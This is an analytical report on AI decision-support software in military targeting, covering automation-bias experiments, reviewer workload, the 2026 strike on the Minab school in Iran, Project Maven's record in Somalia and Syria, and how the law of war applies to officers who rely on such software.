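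Shereshevsky (2026) evidently describes the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither the abstract nor the essay gives the size of the effect.

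This result seriously challenges the view that recommending targets amounts to selecting them, because that view depends on people going along with the software. But comparing sources doesn't test whether people catch errors. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of strikes based on human intelligence and 80 per cent of those based on software. They are warier of the software, but they could still approve most of its mistakes. If an explanation then raises the 80 per cent to 90, it will also raise approval of mistaken strikes, unless it helps officers tell which are mistaken.

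The study also raises the possibility that errors by human analysts may get less scrutiny than errors by software, if officers approve human intelligence more readily. This fits Crootof's account of the strikes in Afghanistan.

#### Trainee officers and wrong labels

Dobos and colleagues tested whether labels of the kind computer vision produces affect people's decisions to shoot. In 2024 they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong labels and some had none. Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference to how often participants decided correctly.

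The participants knew the labels could be wrong, and they could see the person for themselves. Both facts may have led them to ignore the software. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

Participants ignored the labels, but their own decisions were often wrong. In one set of clips, they did much worse when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that participants viewing the sharper footage decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time for the rifle and 29 per cent for the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of the mistaken shots at people carrying cameras, but the experiment did not detect this benefit.

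#### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine invented scenarios in which the Army used a new AI technology in a large war, and rated their trust in the technology. The scenarios varied at random in features such as the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed.

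The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the lowest level. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system partly under human control, and maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation.

These results are too indirect to contradict claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines, though Lushenko argues that they do. The officers rated imaginary technologies, and nobody gave them a wrong recommendation to catch. An officer could sincerely express distrust of autonomous weapons in a survey and still approve a target uncritically after reviewing hundreds of others that night.

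### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What the study measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Changing an answer after advice | Most switching among people with some AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Following wrong advice | Cadets did so less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approving strikes | Less willingness when the source was software |
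| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Decisions to shoot | No detectable effect of labels |
| Lushenko | Officers at two US war colleges | Stated trust | Lower with civilian deaths and full autonomy |

The findings differ most clearly on whether it matters if advice comes from a person or a machine. Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human intelligence officers, while West Point cadets treated human and AI advisers much the same. Different stakes may explain this, since the cadets were identifying aircraft and the Israelis were deciding whether to approve strikes that could kill civilians. In Lushenko's survey, the risk of civilian deaths also lowered trust.

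The studies suggest that automation bias among military personnel is less inevitable than many critics assume, but the experiments probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in a headquarters. In the aircraft studies, participants answered before they saw the advice, so they already had an opinion to defend, whereas Maven's users see its yellow box on the image from the start. The advice in those studies was also wrong about half the time, and reviewers have less reason to stay alert when a system is nearly always right. Participants handled only 10 or 12 cases in one sitting, rather than hundreds.

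Other differences favour real reviewers. They may have colleagues, a lawyer, several sources of intelligence and years of experience. An analyst who has studied a town for months could notice an error that a cadet would miss. But none of these experiments measured how many bad targets a professional staff catches after 12 hours on duty.

### A day with 1,000 targets

A headquarters with ten reviewers on duty around the clock would need 30 people working eight-hour shifts. If they did nothing else, they could spend 14.4 minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day. That is much longer than the 20 seconds reported in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think that report was probably wrong.

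Fourteen minutes might be enough to check a fuel depot that analysts have already studied for weeks, but it is not long to establish who lives in an apartment building. Reviewers also have fourteen minutes per target only if the targets arrive evenly. If 300 arrive in one hour, the ten reviewers have two minutes for each.

If 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch half of them leave 50 errors, and reviewers who catch a fifth leave 80. The number of good recommendations they reject also matters, as two hypothetical teams show.

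| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 45 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| All rejections | 95 | 200 |
| Errors approved | 50 | 80 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 5.5 per cent | 10 per cent |

Team B rejects a fifth of the good recommendations and a fifth of the bad ones, so its approved list is exactly as unreliable as the list it received. Team A shows much better judgement, even though it rejects less than half as many recommendations and approves more targets.

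A commander may also have good reason to reject a correctly identified target, such as a bridge the army will need next week. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require commanders to attack every lawful target. Shereshevsky worries that software which supplies far more lawful targets will make commanders less willing to hold back, even if every recommendation is accurate.

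### Remedies for weak review

Some research supports independent second checks. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. The second reviewer should use different evidence where possible. In the example, a second team that caught half of the remaining 50 errors would leave 25. But suppose 30 of the original 100 errors came from an old map that both teams used, so neither could spot them. If the first team caught 50 of the other 70, and the second caught the same share of the remaining 20, about 36 errors would get through.

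Checking every target twice also halves the time for each check, to 7.2 minutes. A headquarters could reserve second checks for homes, crowded areas and targets that rest on a single source. It could also ask reviewers to record their own assessment before they see the software's label, as the aircraft experiments did. Those experiments did not test whether this order reduces errors, but it would show when reviewers changed their minds after seeing the label.

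Some checks need not depend on the reviewer. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that verification must take place at every stage and that precautions beyond the human operator are sometimes necessary. For example, the software could block a target from being sent for approval if the latest photograph of it was more than a week old.

Planted errors would test reviewers directly. Airports already test screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. A headquarters could add fictitious targets with known faults, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, and count how many of them reviewers reject. Researchers in the aircraft experiments had planted the wrong advice themselves, so they could measure how often people followed it. If reviewers caught 25 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate for similar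 errors would probably lie between about 36 and 64 per cent.

The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot the fakes. The headquarters would also need a reliable way to stop a planted target from reaching a weapon, so exercises are a safer place to start than a live target list.

Evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The cadets in their own study responded to a description of testing that did not indicate whether the advice was right. Dobos and colleagues gave trainees a general warning, which may have led them to disregard correct labels as well as wrong ones.

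A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate and helps the reviewer decide what to check. A note that the latest image is five weeks old would often help more, because the reviewer can ask for a new one.

The evidence for minimum review times is weaker. Time pressure may have increased reliance on advice in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Anna Greipl argues that time requirements may reduce the risk but are unlikely to be enough. A reviewer can spend 20 minutes looking at the same outdated image, or leave the file open without reading it.

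A minimum review time would still limit volume. At 20 minutes per target, the ten reviewers could finish 720 in a day, and the other 280 would have to wait. A commander under pressure would probably want to waive the rule on the days when it mattered most.

Logging rejections could show whether the other remedies worked, though it would not catch errors by itself. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that operators, commanders and legal advisers should document their decisions in a form that supports independent review. Marijan gives no data on the proposal's effects. A log could do harm if commanders used it to criticise officers who rejected more targets than their colleagues.

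### The record that would settle the question

Investigators would need a random sample of approved targets, including some that the force never struck, as well as a list of rejected recommendations. The list is not enough by itself, because Team B's would be longer than Team A's. For each recommendation, the log should record what the software displayed, which evidence the reviewer opened, how long the review took, and the reason for the decision.

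A separate team would then work out which recommendations were wrong, without knowing what the reviewer had decided. Rejected targets may be easier to check, since the building is often still standing. The sample would have to be large, because at Team A's error rate, 200 approved targets would contain only about 11 mistakes, too few to reliably compare busy and quiet days.

The same log should include targets proposed by human analysts, with similar evidence and time for review. It would then show whether reviewers who missed the software's errors were any better at catching the analysts' errors.

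Investigators would also have to track each target after it is rejected. An officer might reject a building at midnight, and a colleague might approve it at six because it has returned to the top of the list, with no new evidence. The log would then contain a rejection even though the building was still bombed.

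## Civilian harm in Iran and Somalia

People who think AI only advises expect fewer mistakes per strike. Their critics expect more harm overall, because more strikes produce more errors. Both could be right, as an example with invented figures shows. An air force carries out 200 strikes a month, and 4 per cent of them kill civilians. Software then cuts that share to 2 per cent and lets the force carry out 1,000 strikes a month. Each strike is half as likely to kill civilians, but the number that do rises from 8 a month to 20.

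Most of the public evidence on real wars comes from Iran, where reporters have reconstructed one disastrous strike in detail, and Somalia, where a monitoring group has counted strikes and deaths before and after Project Maven arrived.

### The opening strikes on Iran

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israeli campaign in Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. Klare reports that two weeks into the war, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had combined sensor data into one picture of the battlefield, matched targets to friendly units and generated strike plans.

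Most of that concerns how to strike rather than what to strike. But The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number the campaign hit, though they may not have been the same targets.

It is unclear how many of the targets staff had prepared before the war. Central Command reviewed targets before operations began, according to The Decoder, and armed forces normally keep folders on likely adversaries for years. If analysts had built up, say, 900 of the 1,000 folders over a decade, Maven's main contribution was to match old targets to weapons quickly, and the main danger was that some folders were out of date. If software found most of the targets in the final week, detection errors would matter more. The best-documented error of the campaign involved out-of-date target information.

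In July, Admiral Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### A school recorded as a military site

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood inside the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the building once belonged to the base. Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

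The change was publicly visible. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls and separate entrances appear to have divided the school from the base by 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had also been online for years, as the title of The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates.

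One US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder attributes this to the Los Angeles Times, which also reported that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets never learned that the building was a school.

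The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering updates by hand. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Faster software only delivers a wrong entry like Minab's sooner, unless it also checks the entry against newer information.

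The no-strike list should have been a second barrier. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024 and led its work on civilian harm assessments, told the Associated Press that the centre had been updating the list until Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the centre's staff. According to Erfan, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon cut its civilian harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. This is consistent with Crootof's figure of about 166 people hired, a tenth of which is about 17. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

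Bryant has a stake in saying that the office mattered. The cuts cannot be the whole explanation, because the military had misclassified the school for years before Hegseth arrived, and Bryant says people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date while he worked there. But a specialist whose job was to look for schools might well have found this one with a web search, and by February 2026 Central Command had one such specialist for the whole region.

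Vetting, the optional check on the intelligence behind a target, would have been another chance to catch an error. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

### The strike and the toll

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 am, and teachers in Minab started phoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Many families had not arrived when the first missile hit, at around 11:16 according to a teacher and 11:20 according to a newspaper (both accounts collected by Airwars, 2026). A second missile followed soon afterwards. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved some pupils into the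 prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too.

Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. An Iranian official said there were three hits, and the Associated Press could not verify how many there were. The Business Standard described satellite images showing signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school. This pattern suggests a planned attack on the whole compound, with the school treated as another military building, rather than a stray missile.

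The counts of the dead have moved as investigators matched names to remains.

| Count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | 168 | At least 110 |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, victims identified by name | 157, and possibly as many as 168 | 123 |
| Some US press reports | At least 175 | Most of them |

The early figures were hard to check. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) mentions the internet blackout among the obstacles, and an Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 per cent of the bodies were at first unidentifiable. The figure of 175 appears in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The Airwars count is the best to use because its researchers looked for independent sources for each name. Its page still contains an older minimum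 of 152 from before they finished that search.

### Changing explanations

In March, Gizmodo relayed a New York Times report that the military's investigation would probably blame outdated targeting data. Albergotti's sources said the same month that people, not AI, were at fault. Albergotti adds that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

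Old data explains why the record was wrong, but not why nobody caught the error. According to The Decoder, The New York Times found that the imagery used was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. If the commercial image from 2018 already showed a playground, the military's later image probably did too. Reviewers may have missed it because the image was less sharp or taken from a bad angle, or because they read the file's label and did not look closely at the picture.

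President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame for the strike, and said as late as June, "I don't think it was us". By then a preliminary US assessment had attributed the strike to an American Tomahawk.

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated, according to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and has a motive to repeat such a claim, but O'Connor, writing for Newsweek, also lists ignored warnings among the causes that US officials have given to reporters. CNN also reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

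If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that some of the intelligence was old and went ahead without rechecking it, which is worse than not knowing. The decision may have been less deliberate than it sounds. If much of the data in a database is years old, warnings about outdated intelligence could appear on hundreds of targets at once, and a commander with a day to prepare might waive them all. The reports do not establish how many warnings there were or who saw them.

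In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account, citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, investigators found three failures that compounded one another: outdated intelligence, the cuts to civilian protection staff, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) also reports that Bloomberg's sources cited excessive trust in AI, as well as old intelligence and late updates to satellite imagery. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline claim that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes further than the findings it describes.

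With Maven, staff built and vetted lists of proposed targets in minutes rather than hours. Some people at Central Command also reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Dobos and colleagues would call this an error of omission.

CNN reported that a database produced warnings, but Bloomberg's sources said the warning they were waiting for never came. It is not obvious how both accounts could be true. MIDB or a related system may have marked the intelligence as old and Maven may not have displayed the mark, which would be a design fault. Or commanders may have waived the warnings before the target reached the staff who were relying on Maven, which would be a command decision. Only the full review could distinguish between these explanations.

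Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The addition shows that Palantir could build such a check within months, but it does not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, since software can work as designed and still lack a check that its users assume it has.

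On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the review had been nearly complete for months. O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. By contrast, when a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

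### Would it have happened without Maven?

The strike might well have happened without the AI platform. The military had listed the building as a naval facility since before the platform existed, and staff working by hand would have started from the same entry. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without any such software. Any one of several fixes unrelated to AI might have saved the children: a link between the analyst's tool and the database, a current photograph, an up-to-date no-strike list, or a commander who took the warning seriously. This is good evidence for the organisational view.

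The argument that AI contributed rests on the speed of targeting. A staff that needed hours for each target could not have finalised 1,000 of them in the time it had. It would have attacked fewer sites on the first day and might have left out a minor naval building on which the intelligence was old. It might also have kept that building, because a fixed site on file for years is one of the easiest targets to prepare. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how high Minab ranked on the target list.

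This evidence counts most against the advisory view. Its supporters expect the software to free time for judgement, but Bloomberg's sources said staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, so political leaders as well as the software caused the shortage of time, although the software also made the order look achievable.

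Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He also says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Palantir's update after Minab is consistent with that point.

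One strike is not enough to judge whether the campaign was more or less careful than earlier ones. If the school was the only misidentified site among the first 1,000, the error rate was very low, at 0.1 per cent. If it was only the error that reporters could see, the rate could be many times higher. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities in Iran. Airwars, in its record of another incident, quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that the 38 sites other than the school "did not have a US munition nexus at all". Israel was bombing too, so even if Cooper is right about US munitions, the joint campaign may still have damaged those sites.

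Investigators could audit the targeting by drawing 200 of the first day's targets at random and checking what each site was used for on 28 February. Even if they found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent, so a larger sample would be better. They could also give the old target folders, including the one for the Minab school, to two groups of targeting staff who had not seen them before, one with Maven and one without, and allow both groups the same amount of time. The main problem would be the database if both groups approved the school, and the software if only the group with Maven did.

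### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
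|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

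The higher toll per strike may be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the gap of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The figures are consistent with either a large increase in the danger to civilians per strike or no change.

US military policy in Somalia also changed in 2017. Before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and used private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges these changes, any of which could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even if no algorithm were involved.

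The timing supports the change of rules as an explanation for the increase in strikes. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* gives 19 strikes for 2016, also from Airwars data. If the two counts match, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes came after 2016, nearly all of them in 2017 and before Maven. The annual pace had therefore more than doubled before Maven. It then rose by about another 70 per cent, to some 76 a year. Maven may have contributed to the second increase, but strikes were already rising so steeply that they would probably have kept increasing for a while without it.

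How much anyone used the software is also uncertain. Manson recounts that the special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. It is unclear how long the algorithms stayed disconnected, but the longer they did, the fewer of the 153 strikes Maven could have influenced.

Better documentation could also have raised the later count. In early 2019, US Africa Command insisted that 110 strikes since April 2017 had killed more than 800 people, all of them terrorists, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Amnesty International had just reported 14 civilian deaths from five of those strikes. The command then reviewed its records and admitted that a strike in April 2018 had killed two civilians (U.S. Africa Command, 2019). With Amnesty and Congress asking questions, local deaths probably had a better chance of being recorded than in 2016. The command's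 own count was still far too low to be useful. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents listing allegations that US and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019, a year in which the command acknowledged none.

Airwars' two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years. *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived Airwars page from 2025, estimates 91 to 167 deaths from declared or likely US actions over almost 19 years, and the low end of that range is below the four-year total. The new analysis covers all alleged US strikes, which may include some with weaker evidence that US forces were responsible. Researchers may also have added deaths since the 2025 page. If the share of doubtful cases differed between the two periods, it would affect the comparison between them.

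Shabibi rightly concludes that no evidence shows the AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures. The Intercept titled the same analysis *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which could easily lead readers to conclude that AI caused the rise, a claim the data do not support.

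Manson's reporting gives a reason for concern that does not depend on the counts. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of Somali drone video, and Manson reports that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there, which was true at least for the Americans.

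### The vehicle at Barisha

The software's role is clearer in one strike in Syria. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was travelling with two friends on his way home from work at an olive press. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Helicopter fire killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

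If this account is right, then without the detection the vehicle would probably have driven past, unless someone noticed it a minute later. At Minab, by contrast, the reported failure was that Maven added nothing to a target the military already had on file.

The software was also correct that there was a vehicle at Barisha, but it did not establish who was inside or where they were going. The commander had to decide that during a raid, when an unknown vehicle nearby might have been carrying armed men. An accuracy test would count the detection as a success. In such cases, better detection can endanger civilians, because a force that notices more vehicles has more chances to misjudge one.

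The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the US public radio network, but never released the results. A single incident also doesn't reflect the opposite case, in which software spots a family that observers missed and a commander holds fire. Such cases are much less likely to become public because they produce no claims of harm.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

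Maven spread from one command to another over several years, so its effect on civilian harm can be estimated by comparing commands that had it with similar commands that did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 strikes by one command harmed civilians before it received the software, and 12 of every 100 did afterwards. Suppose also that a similar command without Maven went from 10 to 15 over the same years, because the US government had loosened the rules for both. Looking only at the first command, the software would appear to have increased harm. Compared with the second, the first command harmed civilians in about 3 fewer strikes per 100 than it would have without Maven.

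Researchers would need to run the same comparison on the number of strikes. If Maven doubled the number of strikes from 100 to 200 while reducing the share that harm civilians from 15% to 12%, the number of strikes that harm civilians would rise from 15 to 24. That total would show whether civilian harm increased, but not whether the extra strikes were worth it, since some might shorten a war or prevent an attack.

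For a fair comparison, the two commands would have to be fighting in similar places, against similar targets and under the same rules, which seems unlikely for Somalia and Syria. Investigators would also have to look equally hard for civilian deaths in both countries. A simpler test, using Somalia alone, would compare the months between the rule change and December 2017 with the months that followed. It would cover few strikes, but the looser rules would apply in both periods.

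All of these tests require knowing which strikes used AI. Airwars investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in February 2024, and believes it may be the first civilian death from an AI-assisted strike that the US military has officially accepted. When Airwars and The Independent asked about it, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in a particular strike. Maven logs changes to each target, so that information ought to be recoverable for strikes run through the platform.

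The deaths are also becoming harder to count, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that the command acknowledged 106 strikes in the country between the start of 2026 and 3 December.

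## Whether the law of war and weapons policy cover decision support

The law of war applies to an attack planned with decision support software just as it does to one planned on paper. But the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not cover most of this software, and the longest-running international talks concern weapons that fire by themselves.

### What the law requires of people who rely on software

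The main rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to it, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the provisions relevant here are widely recognised as customary law, which binds every state.

Article 57 of the protocol places the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". An analyst who builds a target folder helps to plan the attack, and the commander who approves it decides. Software has no legal duties, so its recommendation cannot relieve the analyst or the commander of theirs. It is less clear whether the duty also applies to an engineer who connected the data feeds years before anyone planned an attack.

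Under the rule of distinction, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A label that was correct in 2013 may therefore be legally wrong in 2026. If there is doubt about whether a school has a military use, the attacker must presume that it does not. Suppose software estimates a 70 per cent chance that a school houses a command post, and there is no other evidence. The remaining 30 per cent looks like ordinary doubt, so the presumption should protect the school. But the law doesn't set a percentage for doubt, so a developer cannot simply program the presumption as a cut-off score.

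Proportionality depends on what the commander expects before the strike. A commander who mistakes a school for an empty naval store will expect almost no civilian deaths and will judge the strike proportionate, so the assessment is reliable only if the information behind it has been checked well.

Those checks must include everything feasible given the time, resources and situation. If a mobile launcher is about to fire, a second look at the video may be the only feasible check. If a building has stood in the same place for years, staff can order a new satellite image and wait for it. Just Security concludes that target data must at least be reasonably current. The attacker also has a duty of constant care, which continues after approval.

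Decision-support software can help create a shortage of time to verify targets. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot use that shortage as an excuse if it chose the AI-enabled method of attack that caused it. A military lawyer could answer that speed has military value, because aircraft that survive the first day may disperse on the second. That is a good argument for striking aircraft on a runway quickly, but not for rushing a strike on a minor building that will still be there next week.

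#### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a commander's view of proportionality against that of a reasonable military commander. Dorsey describes this standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information available at the time.

Commanders have always relied on their staffs, and nobody expects them to redo an analyst's work. Relying on software can be reasonable on similar terms, if the commander knows how it has performed on this kind of target, how old its data are and what other evidence supports the recommendation. A commander who knows that a model mislabels vehicles in snow but approves a strike in a snowstorm based only on its output would probably be acting unreasonably.

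The case is harder when nobody told the commander about the snow. Human Rights Watch argues that without adequate testing, a force lacks the information it needs to comply with the law, whether or not a particular strike goes wrong. By that reasoning, much of the fault lies with the people who put the system into service.

The standard could also weaken, because it refers to what competent commanders do. If most of them come to approve recommendations in two minutes, that may start to look reasonable. Human Rights Watch wants states to set out in their doctrine how they will prevent this.

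### Whether speed, error and bias undermine the duties

Dorsey and Bo accept that the law applies, but they argue that the software's speed, its errors and the biases it encourages can leave people responsible for duties they can no longer perform. These problems are worse in combination, because haste and misplaced trust weaken the human review meant to correct the software's errors.

Dorsey makes a similar argument about proportionality. Software may estimate that a strike will kill three civilians, and a drone crew may then report that a market has opened next door. Anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears, may lead the commander to raise the estimate only to six when a fresh assessment would give 40.

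Militaries were using numbers in this way before AI. The United States and some allies have set a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", and a strike expected to kill fewer civilians than that number might not need higher-level approval. Dorsey worries that the number replaces judgement about each attack with a standing permission, and that software will speed this up. The danger is real, but depends on how a force uses the number. A rule that a general must approve any strike expected to kill five or more civilians still allows a major to refuse one expected to kill two. The rule becomes unlawful in practice if the major stops asking whether the target justifies two civilian deaths.

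One reply is that no new law is needed, because the existing duties apply whatever tool an officer uses, and trusting a machine is no defence for failing to verify a target. This is right about who has the duty. But if an officer cannot find out why the software proposed a building, and has no other evidence, the duty to verify requires the officer to refuse the strike or wait. A force that applied this consistently would have to turn down many fast recommendations.

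Dorsey and Bo's case is weaker on how often reviewers fail. The experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel suggest that people do not always trust software uncritically. Dorsey also grants that these tools can help prevent violations. The legal argument shows a serious risk, but the size of that risk depends on how well reviewers perform in real headquarters.

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to review decision support tools on this basis. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a program that ranks targets falls into any of these categories. A review before purchase would still be useful, because someone would have to ask for error rates before a war, when there is time to act on them.

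### Minab under the law of war

Just Security separates three questions about the strike on the Minab school: whether it broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible.

It finds strong grounds for a breach. The school was a civilian building, whatever the database recorded, so a strike directed at it on its face violated the rule of distinction. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful satisfies the rule. The argument then depends on whether the belief was reasonable, and so on what staff did to check it.

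Failure to check would be a separate breach. Just Security stresses that the site was fixed, that the data were years out of date and that unclassified satellite images showed the change. It also describes the area as "non-denied", which overstates how accessible Iran was, although satellites could still observe the site. The Pentagon could argue that it had too many targets to recheck them all on the first day, but that argument is weaker because the building had been on the list for years.

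A military lawyer's review would not have exposed the mistake if the lawyer relied on the same outdated label. It is also unclear whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit and before the later ones did, as the duty of constant care may have required.

#### Negligence or intent

The two legal analyses disagree most about whether there was a war crime. Just Security applies the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, under which a person commits this crime only by intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. On the facts it had, nobody in the targeting chain appeared to know that the building was a school, and even gross negligence would not be enough for a war crime.

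Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, agrees that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo finds the failure at Minab so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff at least consciously accepted the risk.

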